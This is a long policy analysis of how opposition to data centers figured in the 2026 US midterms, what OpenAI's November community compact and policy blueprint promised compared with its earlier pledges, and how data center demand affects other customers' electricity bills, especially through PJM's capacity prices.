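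Elsewhere, too, voters who disliked data centers often had two candidates who claimed to agree with them. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had spent years courting data centers, imposed new rules in August after his Republican challenger accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for senator, called for a one-year statewide moratorium.

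### What voters said about their own votes

In both the NBC News and CBS News exit polls, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community. But surveys gave very different answers about how much the issue affected their vote. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), by the pollster who built the Data Centers on the Ballot tracker, compares those answers.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
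| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centers to your vote? | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, October 29 | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 issues |

OpenAI, which stood to benefit from a low figure, paid for TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters. But the survey included an experiment on question wording that is useful regardless of who paid. TrueDot split the sample at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote; 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% of all respondents reported an influence. The wording alone caused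 the 24-point difference.

The NBC question was closer to the first version, so its 56% is probably too high an estimate of the share of votes the issue influenced. The 3% is probably too low because it leaves out everyone for whom data centers were a second or third reason. Even if the 33% is accurate, it does not mean that a third of voters changed sides. A lifelong Democrat who liked Brown a little more because of the data center ads would be in that 33% but would have voted for Brown anyway.

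Other issues mattered to more people than data centers did. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% the cost of living, followed by the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). The AP reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. Its survey found that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Garofalo (2026) added in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that the party out of power usually wins midterms. Together, these factors explain a Democratic victory even without the data center issue, although Garofalo thought few people had predicted one this large.

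Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it that people could see and vote against. That seems broadly right. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, the most common answer. Someone who tells a pollster "cost of living" may be thinking partly of a power bill and the data center they blame for it, so polls cannot cleanly separate the two issues.

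Voters in battleground districts came to prefer Democrats on AI data centers, according to Climate Power. The group released a post-election poll by Hart Research that found Democrats ahead by 21 points on the issue, whereas neither party had an edge in August. But Democrats probably led on many issues in a landslide year, and Climate Power wants them to act on the finding.

Opposition to data centers often did not change a Republican's vote. CBS News found that 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, along with 87% of Democrats and 78% of independents. Yet CBS News noted in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that Republicans still mostly voted for Republican candidates. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers argued that the backlash and the Democratic sweep were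 related. They relied on an August survey of 1,000 adults, which can't show how opposition to data centers affected votes in November.

### What happened in counties with data centers

Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, made the best attempt to measure how data centers affected actual votes. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) described its analysis of 1,540 counties in 16 states. Within each state, the group compared the shift toward Democrats in counties with large data centers to the shift in counties without them. This removes the national swing, which affects both groups.

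Counties with large data centers shifted 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats. The pattern appeared in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator. Among deep-red counties, which Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024, the gap was 2.1 points for those that already had large data centers. For those that had only proposals, it was 1.1 points after the group adjusted for past voting, recent voting trends, population, race and whether the county was rural or urban.

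The smaller figure is more trustworthy because of those adjustments. Developers look for land with good power lines, often on the edge of a growing metropolitan area, and such places may be moving toward Democrats for other reasons. Humans First itself cautioned that it had found an association, not proof of a cause.

In deep-red counties with data centers, the Republican vote total fell by an extra 1.1%, while the Democratic total showed no significant change. That looks more like Republicans staying home than switching sides. Democrats seem to have won few people over in these counties, although Zac McCrary, a Democratic pollster, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the issue offered them a rare chance to make inroads in rural areas.

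An effect of one or two points could decide a close race, but not a landslide. Even if the full 2.2 points had applied to every county in Ohio, and all of those votes had moved from Husted to Brown, the margin would have changed by 4.4 points, and Brown won by about five. However, Brown's ads reached people all over Ohio, including those in counties without data centers. If the ads lowered Husted's vote equally everywhere, a comparison between counties would not show that effect. The analysis therefore measures only the extra effect of having a data center nearby, and the effect of the issue as a whole could be larger.

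### The defeated "boosters"

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. It concluded that lawmakers with the most pro-AI records were the most likely to lose.

That conclusion depends on the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which the article does not give. If the share was 80%, 15 Republicans picked at random would include 13 or more boosters about 40% of the time, so the result would be unremarkable. If the share was only 50%, that would happen about once in 270 tries, and the result would be striking.

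The true share of boosters among the losers may well have been high. Newsweek's average score on data centers was 3.64 for congressional Republicans, on the booster side of the scale, and 1.97 for Democrats. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found a strikingly partisan split when it sorted members by their comments. In an election that went badly for Republicans, most of the losers would therefore be boosters even if nobody had voted on AI.

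A fair test would compare Republican boosters with Republican skeptics in districts that were equally competitive beforehand, using the full list of losers. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and had 259 by November 6, so the count of 15 losers was an early one. The booster score covers jobs, safety and national security as well as data centers, so it only loosely measures what the ads were attacking.

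Newsweek counts two boosters among the five defeated Republican senators but gives their share as 60% instead of 40%. It probably meant to include Graham, whom the article mentions next as a large recipient of AI donations. Taking donations is not the same as having a booster's record, and five senators are too few to show a pattern either way.

Some evidence points the other way. Reason, which thought data centers did matter, noted that Democrats who featured them prominently in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did less to set Democrats apart. A simpler explanation is that campaigns spend money where races are close, so the Democrats with the most ads of any kind would tend to have smaller margins than those in safe seats. This comparison and the 13 boosters are therefore equally weak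 evidence about the issue's effect.

### Was the local vote just a vote for Democrats?

Democrats won widely, but voters evidently judged ballot measures separately from candidates, which counts against the idea that the local measures passed because people were voting for whatever Democrats favored. Across the country on the same day, many liberal initiatives failed and conservative ones passed while Democratic candidates were winning, the journalist David Weigel wrote in remarks quoted by Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026).

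Restrictions won about three-quarters of the vote on average, and just over half of the measures were in Ohio, where Brown beat Husted by about five points. Unless the Ohio towns that voted on them were far more Democratic than the rest of the state, many of Husted's voters must also have voted against data centers.

Such split voting also gives reason to doubt that data centers decided many races for office. A Republican voter in Trenton or Piqua could support a data center ban and Husted on the same ballot. Where there was no such measure, opponents of data centers could only vote against candidates, so the issue may have lost Republicans more votes there.

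## What did OpenAI promise two days later, and how much was new?

OpenAI published the National Community Compact on November 5, but it had already been making promises to the neighbors of its data centers for most of 2026. The two most complete sets of promises were in a January plan and an August letter to the governor of Texas.

### The January plan

OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) appeared a year after the company announced Stargate. The program's goal was 10 GW of US capacity by 2029, and OpenAI said its planned sites in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan already took it well past halfway. The document said every Stargate site would get its own community plan, shaped by local concerns.

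OpenAI's central pledge was to pay its own way on energy so that its operations would not raise other people's electricity prices. At some sites the project would fund its own power plants and batteries, and at others it would pay for new generation and transmission lines. OpenAI's three examples all relied on partners. In Wisconsin, the developers were paying for all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate. In Michigan, the utility DTE would supply the Saline site from existing plants and a new battery that the project would pay for. In Milam County, Texas, the developer SB Energy planned to build most of the site's power supply itself.

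The plan's other commitments were less firm. OpenAI would prioritize cooling systems that use little water, set up training programs called OpenAI Academies (the first in Abilene, Texas), and engage with labor unions. It would also work with utilities on running its sites as flexible loads, meaning they would cut their electricity use when the grid is short of power. The plan did not address noise, nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) or publishing each site's water and power use. It also left open who would pay for a utility's new equipment if a project fell through.

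### The letter to Texas

By early August, Texas had paused projects seeking a connection to the grid, and Governor Greg Abbott had set out the standards the state expected data center developers to meet. In a letter dated August 7, OpenAI (2026) promised to meet them. Uday Ruddarraju, the company's chief technology officer for compute, told Abbott that the standards largely matched what OpenAI already did.

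The letter went further than the January plan in two ways. OpenAI said it would work with host communities on noise, light, traffic, emergency response and setbacks (the distance between a building and its neighbors). It also promised to give the state and local communities timely information about its projects, including their electricity and water use and any public incentives.

On costs, however, the letter was narrower than the January plan. The January plan covered every Stargate site, while this commitment covered only "OpenAI-developed projects". In January OpenAI had also promised that its operations would not raise prices. Now it promised only that households and small businesses would not pay for the infrastructure its projects needed. That promise does not cover larger customers such as factories, or increases in household bills for other reasons, such as a higher market price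 for power.

Whatever goodwill the letter earned was with a governor who lost in November.

Another announcement that August, about a site in southern Ohio, was closer to the later compact. OpenAI promised to publish an annual report on local hiring, community investment, water use and energy use there. It also said it would work with residents and local groups on an "Ohio Community Compact" of specific, public measures. OpenAI had therefore used the word "compact" and promised an annual report more than two months before the election.

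### Which sites the compact covers

OpenAI introduced the compact and its policy blueprint together in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The company wrote that the communities hosting its infrastructure should have "a clear say" and argued that building more computing capacity in the United States would help lower the cost of AI.

The compact applies only to future US sites that OpenAI owns and operates. This limit matters because AI companies often don't own the data centers they use. Oracle is a partner at the Stargate sites in Abilene, Saline and Port Washington, and Microsoft is the partner at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. None of the four is a future site, so the people who rallied against the Saline project and the Port Washington voters who in April demanded a say over large tax districts get none of the new promises, though they still have the January plan.

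The compact has more clauses than the January plan but covers fewer places. By January, OpenAI had already planned more than 5 GW of capacity, most of which is probably outside the compact.

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for the limit. It can promise to publish noise studies for a building it runs, but at a site that Oracle runs it would need Oracle's consent. But OpenAI is the customer these partners are building for, so it could require such terms in its contracts, and in January it made promises about partners' sites. The limit would also let OpenAI avoid the commitments at a future site by renting it from a developer, since the site would not count as one it owns.

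### Electricity and the grid

OpenAI promises to pay the full cost of the electricity its sites use and of the infrastructure needed to serve them, according to *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that this repeats the January pledge. Such pledges were also no longer unusual in the industry. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had made a similar one in February, and Google made one on November 5, the same day as OpenAI, for a $17 billion data center it plans to build in Wyoming. Paying these costs may not be enough to protect other customers' bills.

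The clause on financial assurances is more original. A financial assurance is money or a guarantee pledged in advance so that others do not bear the cost if a project is delayed, reduced or canceled. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for a data center that never opens. Without a guarantee, the utility's other customers may have to pay much of the bill. A promise to pay for grid upgrades is worth little if the company has abandoned the project or run out of money.

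OpenAI says it will provide these assurances before major spending begins. That is the right time, because the utility's other customers are at financial risk as soon as it places its first large equipment order. Their protection would depend on the amount and form of the assurances. A bank's guarantee for the full $300 million would protect them far more than OpenAI's own written promise to cover part of it.

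Reports differ on whether OpenAI also promised to use less power at peak times. Deutscher wrote that OpenAI will scale back its data centers' power draw when demand is particularly high. EconoTimes reported an agreement for only one planned site, in Effingham County, Georgia, where the utility can cut deliveries by up to 1,000 MW during high demand. For other places, it reported only the blueprint's proposal that sites able to cut their use should get easier connections to the grid.

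The EconoTimes version is probably right, because it is more specific and fits the January plan, in which OpenAI spoke of developing strategies for flexible operation but did not commit to any particular cut. On this reading, OpenAI has agreed to cuts in Georgia and would like something in return for agreeing to them elsewhere.

### Water, construction and noise

Each site will have its own water plan, with a preference for closed-loop or low-water cooling. The preference dates from January. Such cooling can greatly reduce water use. OpenAI cited the mayor of Abilene, who said that the Stargate site there would use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. But the preference doesn't limit water use, so OpenAI could still choose a design that uses more water where water is cheap.

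OpenAI will also publish each site's water and electricity consumption. That may be more useful to residents than the preference, because they could use the figures to check a claim like the one about Abilene. Residents would see a bad figure only after the site had opened, but it would still matter to the next town OpenAI approached.

OpenAI also promised to publish its construction plans for residents, along with the potential effects on traffic, noise and lighting, Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers*.

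Accounts of the noise clause differ on timing. EconoTimes reported a promise of independent noise studies before operations begin and every year afterward, while Deutscher reported a promise of noise projections before construction begins. Both may be right, since a developer can estimate noise from the plans and an acoustics firm can measure it once the fans and generators are in place.

Residents would want both. A projection made before construction can still lead to design changes, such as moving the cooling fans to the far side of the building. Once a site is ready to open, the remaining remedies are mostly walls, quieter fans and limits on testing the generators. Only the annual studies would measure the noise people live with.

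Neither account mentions a maximum noise level. Voters in Perry, Ohio, had just required developers who want local tax breaks to accept noise limits, which are a stronger protection than a yearly report.

### Are NDAs ruled out, or just not required?

Seetharaman reported that OpenAI would no longer use NDAs with public officials when discussing or negotiating future sites, and Deutscher reported a pledge not to use them. Sataua's Fortune article, *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers* (2026), gave a narrower version, in which OpenAI will not require officials to sign an NDA as a condition of discussions or negotiations.

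The narrower version is probably closer to the compact's wording, because reporters often drop qualifiers from a promise and seldom add them. TechRadar also wrote about OpenAI moving away from *requiring* NDAs.

The difference matters most in a small county that badly wants the investment. If OpenAI has promised only not to require an NDA, it could still offer one, and an official afraid of losing the investment could sign it.

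According to all the accounts, OpenAI will keep some information confidential. Deutscher quoted exceptions for security information, trade secrets, and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The last phrase could easily cover even a company's name while it is still buying farmland. Residents most need to know about a project in those early months, so the value of this clause depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets the exception.

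### Jobs, local money and the local compact

OpenAI promised to publish the number of jobs it expects at each site, work with unions and training providers, and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. The January plan already included the Academies and the work with unions, so the new commitments are the job estimates and the annual reports.

They would be useful because OpenAI's claims about jobs are bold. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects the site in southern Ohio to bring 2,500 long-term jobs with an average salary of $80,000 (Mullick, 2026, *OpenAI launches campaign to win public support for data centers*). That would be a payroll of $200 million a year, in an industry known for employing few people once construction ends.

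Lehane argues that the work will continue long after the building opens because the hardware will need upgrading every three to five years. This is plausible, since a large site could be replacing some of its servers at almost any time. But specialist crews who travel from site to site could do much of that work, leaving fewer jobs for local people. An annual hiring report could show how many jobs go to residents if it counts them separately from visiting workers.

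OpenAI also promised sustained investment in priorities that it chooses with residents. Its examples were a $4.8 million grant for school meals in Effingham County and a $6 million joint commitment to childcare in Pike County, Ohio. In January it had mentioned larger sums, such as at least $175 million that its partners would spend on local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin, but it was less clear what part the community had in choosing those priorities.

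OpenAI says each site will have its own local compact, a document of promises that residents will help shape while the project's plans can still change. It also promises to provide a local contact for as long as the site exists and to publish annual progress reports.

OpenAI had already promised in January to tailor a plan to every Stargate site. The main improvement is that residents would have a say before the plan is finished, when they can do more than object to it. This is still much less than the power to refuse a project. Voters in Grove City and Janesville had just given themselves that power over certain large projects.

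### Which promises were new?

| Clause | January 2026 plan | November 2026 compact | Compared with January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and grid costs | OpenAI pays its own way | OpenAI pays the full cost | Repeats |
| Financial assurances | None | In place before major spending | New |
| Water and cooling | Preference for low-water systems | Same preference, plus a water plan for each site | Extends |
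| Water and power use | No promise to publish | Published for each site | New |
| Construction plans | No promise to publish | Published | New |
| Noise | None | Independent studies, repeated every year | New |
| NDAs with officials | None | Not required, with exceptions | New |
| Jobs and training | Academies and work with unions | Published job forecasts and yearly hiring figures | Extends |
| Local investment | Projects developed with partners | Sustained investment in residents' priorities | Extends |
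| Local contact | None | For the life of the site | New |
| Annual progress report | None | For each site | New |
| Site-specific document | A community plan for every Stargate site | A local compact, begun while plans can change | Extends |

By this count, one of the 12 clauses repeats the January plan, four extend it and seven are new. Two of the seven are only partly new. In August, OpenAI had already promised annual reports, including figures on water and energy, for the Ohio site. In November, it extended that promise to all future sites of the same kind.

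The remaining five clauses have no clear precedent in the January plan or the Texas letter: financial assurances, published construction plans, noise studies, the limit on NDAs and the local contact. The financial assurances are the most valuable because they put OpenAI's money at risk. The other four give residents information or someone to call, which is useful because secrecy was one of the main complaints. But none of the four limits a site's noise or its use of water and power, and many opponents object to the resource use itself.

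### The policy blueprint

The compact applies only to OpenAI, and its commitments are voluntary. The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint sets out rules that OpenAI wants for every developer ("compute campus" is OpenAI's name for a large AI data center site). Most critics of the compact would agree with the company's argument, reported by EconoTimes, that voluntary commitments need support from federal, state and local rules.

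Several of the proposals would turn clauses of the compact into law. State utility commissions would require large electricity users to provide financial assurances like OpenAI's, and lawmakers would make developers cover their own electricity costs. A commission can impose such requirements through a large-load tariff, a regulated set of prices and contract terms for very large users. The proposals would also limit developers' nondisclosure agreements and require them to report publicly on water, energy, noise and hiring. OpenAI also wants developers to share their purchasing plans early, so that local suppliers can compete, and employers to use hiring forecasts to help train residents.

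The blueprint goes beyond the compact on tax breaks. OpenAI proposes that governments publish the terms of any tax incentive, attach measurable commitments to it, and have ways to recover the money, called clawbacks, if the developer falls short. If a county forgave $50 million in taxes in return for 500 jobs and only 250 appeared, a clawback in the contract might recover $25 million. The proposal addresses a real grievance, because voters had heard much more about tax breaks than about what the public got for them.

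Three other proposals would help OpenAI build faster or more cheaply.

The first is easier connection to the grid for flexible loads. A utility must be able to meet demand in the few hours of the year when it is highest, perhaps on a very hot afternoon. If a one-gigawatt customer can stop drawing power from the grid during those hours, the utility may be able to serve it the rest of the time with its existing plants and lines. Connecting that customer early makes sense for everyone, as long as it does stop when required. OpenAI would gain a great deal, because a finished data center earns nothing until it has power.

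OpenAI also wants Congress to speed up transmission upgrades, as it has before. DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI Economic Zones for data center permitting* described an earlier blueprint that called for a national transmission act and for special zones where states would speed up permits. In return, local communities would have received some of the computing power. In its September 2025 blueprint, OpenAI (2025) argued for more electricity by comparing the United States with China, which had added 429 GW of generating capacity in a single year, about a third of total American capacity. The arguments about local communities and most of the proposals that would restrict developers came later.

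The last of the three is for Congress to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. Many people want this for the sake of the climate, and cheaper power could help other customers too. But it conflicts a little with OpenAI's promise to pay its own way. If a tax credit covers 30% of the cost of a solar farm that serves an OpenAI site, taxpayers pay that share instead of OpenAI.

Even the stricter proposals would cost OpenAI fairly little. OpenAI has already promised to pay its own grid costs, so a rule requiring every large user to do the same would add little to its expenses while raising costs for competitors that have made no such promise. That is no reason to reject the rule, which would also apply to sites like Saline that the compact leaves out. If lawmakers adopted the blueprint, residents near OpenAI's existing projects could gain more from it than from the compact.

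Neither EconoTimes nor Deutscher mentions any proposal on bans, moratoriums or local votes. OpenAI most likely avoided the subject, since asking Congress to override local bans, or accepting that towns have a right to impose them, would surely have been the main news of the day. The proposals the two outlets describe all concern how companies should build data centers, but in 17 of the 41 local measures, voters had just decided that some or all data centers should not be built.

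### Did the vote cause the promises?

OpenAI gave two accounts of the timing. It told reporters that it had been working on the policies since August, according to Seetharaman. *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* (Moon, 2026) also reports that the company said it was preparing the pledges before the vote. But on the day of the announcement, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action", according to Sataua.

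The dates support the first account. OpenAI was already working on a community compact for Ohio in August. On November 1, two days before the election, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a large publicity campaign to follow the midterms and was considering the name "AI compute campuses", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI即将启动大规模公关宣传* (2026). By November 2 the name was also in English-language headlines, including Hale's (2026) *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*. The same day, OpenAI introduced its Grid Protectors Program, according to the list of announcements on its *Global Affairs* page.

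OpenAI is also unlikely to have written two policy documents, agreed on a dozen commitments and had its lawyers check them all in less than two days, though it could have drafted Lehane's LinkedIn post in an hour. It almost certainly wrote most of the compact before the election and planned to release it afterward.

The compact was probably a response to the same opposition that voters expressed in November, though not to the vote itself. By August, OpenAI could read polls in which large majorities opposed a local data center, and Texas had paused new connections to the grid.

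The day after the election, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the industry needed to do a better job of communicating why data centers can be good for local communities, Mullick reported. Brockman described a publicity problem, while Lehane called for action in his post the next day. The compact has some of each, with a new name for data centers and a promise to guarantee a utility's costs.

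If OpenAI settled the terms before November 3, it did so without knowing how the votes would go, and it may have been willing to offer more once it knew the results.

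## Would the electricity promise protect other customers' bills?

OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its future sites use and of the infrastructure that serves them. If it keeps that promise, other customers should avoid most of the cost of equipment utilities build for those sites. They would still pay more if the sites' demand raised regional power prices, which the promise does not cover. Data centers have already added billions of dollars a year to costs this way in the country's largest power market.

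### How a data center reaches other people's bills

An electricity bill covers the power itself, the plants kept ready to produce it, and the lines that deliver it. A data center can raise other people's bills in four ways.

New lines and substations are the easiest costs to see. To connect a one-gigawatt data center, a utility may need a new substation, a high-voltage line, and stronger lines farther away. It builds them, asks the state commission to approve the expense, and recovers the money through its rates over several decades, with interest and a profit. The commission decides how much each group of customers pays. If it accepts that a new line helps the whole grid, households pay part of the cost, even if the utility would not have built the line without the data center.

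New power plants can raise other customers' bills in much the same way in states such as Georgia, where the main utility owns plants. The utility puts the cost of all its plants into its rates. A new plant usually costs more than an old one that customers have partly paid off, so rates rise unless the data center pays the difference.

In many other states, retail suppliers buy power in a regional market, and a data center can raise the market price. The largest of these markets belongs to PJM, a grid operator that serves 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to POWER Magazine. PJM runs one market for energy, the electricity people use, and another for capacity, in which plant owners earn money for promising to be available at times of peak demand, whether or not their plants then run.

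Before a capacity auction, PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve. Plant owners offer their capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough or the price gets too high. Every seller receives the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer accepted, in dollars per megawatt per day (MW-day). A data center that adds 1% to demand can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys. Energy prices work similarly from hour to hour. Enel North America (2026), which runs programs that pay businesses to cut their power use, explains that the auction price directly influences the capacity charges on customers' bills.

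Finally, other customers could end up paying for equipment built to serve a data center. If a developer cancels a project or builds only half of what it planned, the utility still has the debt, and it will ask the commission to let it collect the money from its remaining customers.

A data center can also lower other customers' bills by paying part of the grid's fixed costs. In *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, Geman (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that steady demand from AI spreads the cost of the grid over more sales. In January, OpenAI likewise said it expected the Saline project in Michigan to pay its share of the local utility's fixed costs. The argument holds as long as the data center pays more than it costs to serve.

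### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a utility spends $1.5 billion on lines, a substation and generating equipment for a 1,000 MW site. It recovers $150 million a year from the site and one million households, the utility's only other customers.

| What happens | The site pays, per year | Households pay, per year | Each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site covers 60% | $90 million | $60 million | $60 more |
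| The site covers everything | $150 million | Nothing | No change |
| The developer cancels, with no guarantee | Nothing | $150 million | $150 more |
| The site covers everything and pays $40 million toward the existing grid | $190 million | $40 million less than before | $40 less |

If OpenAI keeps its promise, households should be in the second or fourth row. Each would be $60 a year better off than in the first row, and much better off than that if the project fails and they would otherwise have had to pay for it.

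Now suppose the utility belongs to a region that buys 100,000 MW of capacity, and the site's demand raises the price by $10 per MW-day. The region's customers together pay $365 million more a year ($10 × 100,000 MW × 365 days). The site buys 1% of the capacity, so it pays 1% of the increase, or $3.65 million. Everyone else pays about $361 million, including about $11 a year from a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak.

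The site has still paid its own bill and its own grid connection in full.

The $11 is much less than the $60, and the household in the fourth row still comes out $29 ahead. But only the local utility's customers get the $40, while everyone in the region pays the $11. A family two states away pays slightly more because of the data center and has no county board to complain to. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing power plants rather than to new construction.

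Compensating everyone would cost the site $361 million a year, more than twice what it pays for the equipment. That may be why OpenAI did not promise to do so.

### Which of these costs does the compact cover?

The compact is strongest on lines and substations. EconoTimes reported that it promises to cover the full cost of electricity "and related infrastructure", which clearly includes a site's own substation and the line that reaches it. It is less clear whether the promise covers upgrades to lines 50 miles away. The utility may say those lines serve everybody, and OpenAI could then say they aren't related to its site.

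Whether the promise protects other customers from the cost of new power plants depends on whether "infrastructure" includes them. The January plan mentioned funding the extra generation that OpenAI's sites require, while the published accounts of the compact mention only electricity, infrastructure and grid upgrades. A site could still pay for a plant through its rates, but only while it remains a customer. If a utility pays off a $1.5 billion plant evenly over 30 years and the data center leaves after 15, $750 million remains to be paid. OpenAI's financial assurances cover a project that is "delayed, reduced or canceled", in EconoTimes' words. A site that opens on time, runs for 15 years and then closes does not obviously fit any of these.

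The assurances are the right remedy for equipment left unpaid for, and their size matters most. In the worked example, a $1.5 billion guarantee would protect households completely, while a $500 million guarantee would leave them paying two-thirds of the cost, or $100 a year per household.

Under the compact, a data center could still raise other customers' bills by pushing up the market price. If a site's own demand raises the capacity price from $315 to $325 and the site pays $325, it has paid the full cost of its electricity, but other customers pay the higher price too. OpenAI's January promise not to raise other people's electricity prices would also cover this increase, if the company meant it literally. A promise to pay one's own costs is easier to keep and to check, because those costs appear on an invoice and the effect on the market price does not.

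### The rise in PJM's capacity prices

Price increases in PJM have been far larger than $10. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026) lists the auction prices.

| Year of delivery, starting in June | Price per MW-day | Temporary price cap? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | No |
| 2025 | $269.92 | No |
| 2026 | $329.17 | Yes |
| 2027 | $333.44 | Yes |
| 2028 | $325.00 | Yes |

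At the 2024 price, a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $32 a year for capacity. At the 2028 price it would pay about $356, an increase of $27 a month. Actual bills vary because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. POWER Magazine noted that, for the same reason, the $16.4 billion total for the latest auction is not the full cost to customers.

The best estimate of data centers' share of the cost comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It calculates what customers would have paid in each auction without the data centers and compares that with the actual result. By this method, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July 2026 auction, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion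 of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

Without data centers, the July auction would have cost about $10.1 billion, which is $6.3 billion less. Spread over PJM's 67 million people, that difference comes to about $94 each. Households pay less than that because businesses pay part of it and data centers have to buy capacity too. A 1,000 MW data center would pay about $119 million a year at the July price.

The estimate includes forecast demand from data centers as well as demand from existing ones. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor linked $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so some of this is unavoidable. But if those projects never open, customers will have paid a higher price for demand that did not exist. A guarantee that covers the cost of a utility's abandoned substation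 would not refund them.

PJM's figures support the monitor's account. Between the auctions for 2026 and 2027, the forecast of peak demand rose by about 5,250 MW, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of that, according to PJM (2025). Plant owners offered only 956 MW more supply in the later auction, according to PJM's account of it. The region fell 6,517 MW short of its reliability target. PJM blamed the shortfall on both the surge in data center demand and problems in global supply chains.

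High prices should attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down, but so far little capacity has been added. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the July 2026 auction, POWER Magazine reported, although the price was 11 times as high as four delivery years earlier. New Jersey's report gives two reasons: investors don't know how much of the forecast data center demand will appear, and PJM keeps considering changes to the market rules. Investors are reluctant to finance a 30-year plant when demand for its power is uncertain.

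The price cap, which PJM agreed to with Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, hides part of the data centers' effect on the price. The monitor estimates that the cap lowered the cost of the December 2025 auction by $9.9 billion. Once the price reaches the cap, extra demand causes a shortage instead of raising the price further, so the fall in the data centers' share from 40% in December to 38% in July doesn't show that their effect was shrinking.

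### Are data centers really to blame?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, puts most of the blame on PJM. The firm spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in the model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and calls the auction badly designed. SemiAnalysis sells its reconstruction to clients, so it has a financial interest in finding faults in PJM's model.

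The two explanations are compatible. Better rules might have lowered the price at the same level of demand, and less demand would have lowered it under the same rules. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. If SemiAnalysis is right, PJM could save customers billions of dollars without turning away any data centers, and OpenAI could not save them that money by being more generous.

Capacity is also only part of the cost of wholesale power. The total cost in PJM rose 54% in 2025, from $43.5 billion to $67 billion (Utility Dive, 2026). In the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by late August, it was $56.7 billion, up 46% from the same period of 2025. Howland (2026) reported that the monitor attributed 9% of that $56.7 billion to data centers. That is about $5 billion. Even if all of it were new, it would explain less than a third of the $18 billion increase.

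A resident of Ohio or New Jersey who blames data centers for a higher bill is partly right. Data centers account for a large part of the rise in capacity costs but, by the monitor's measure, a much smaller part of the rise in total wholesale costs.

### Why studies of retail rates are more reassuring

In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, and the consultancy Brattle compared the electricity prices that customers paid in different American states. They found that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use had grown fastest between 2019 and 2024. Growth appeared to lower average rates, which is consistent with the argument about fixed costs.

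The study is good evidence that growth doesn't have to raise bills, but weaker evidence about data centers in 2026. The comparison ended in 2024, before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers. Many grids still had spare capacity in those years, and a new customer is cheapest to serve when the plants and lines already exist. The average rate also covers all customers, and large ones usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. If a state gains many large customers, its average rate can fall even if every household's rate stays the same.

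A more recent argument for growth comes from Georgia, where OpenAI plans a site in Effingham County. The state is outside PJM, and its main utility, Georgia Power, owns power plants and sets its rates with the state commission, so no regional capacity auction pushes up its customers' bills. The larger risk for them is the cost of new plants.

Georgia Power projects that its agreements with large customers, together with expected growth, will save its customers about $950 million a year from 2029. A typical household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would benefit by at least $15 a month, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). If that is right, the benefit would be at least $180 a year, far more than the $40 a year in the worked example.

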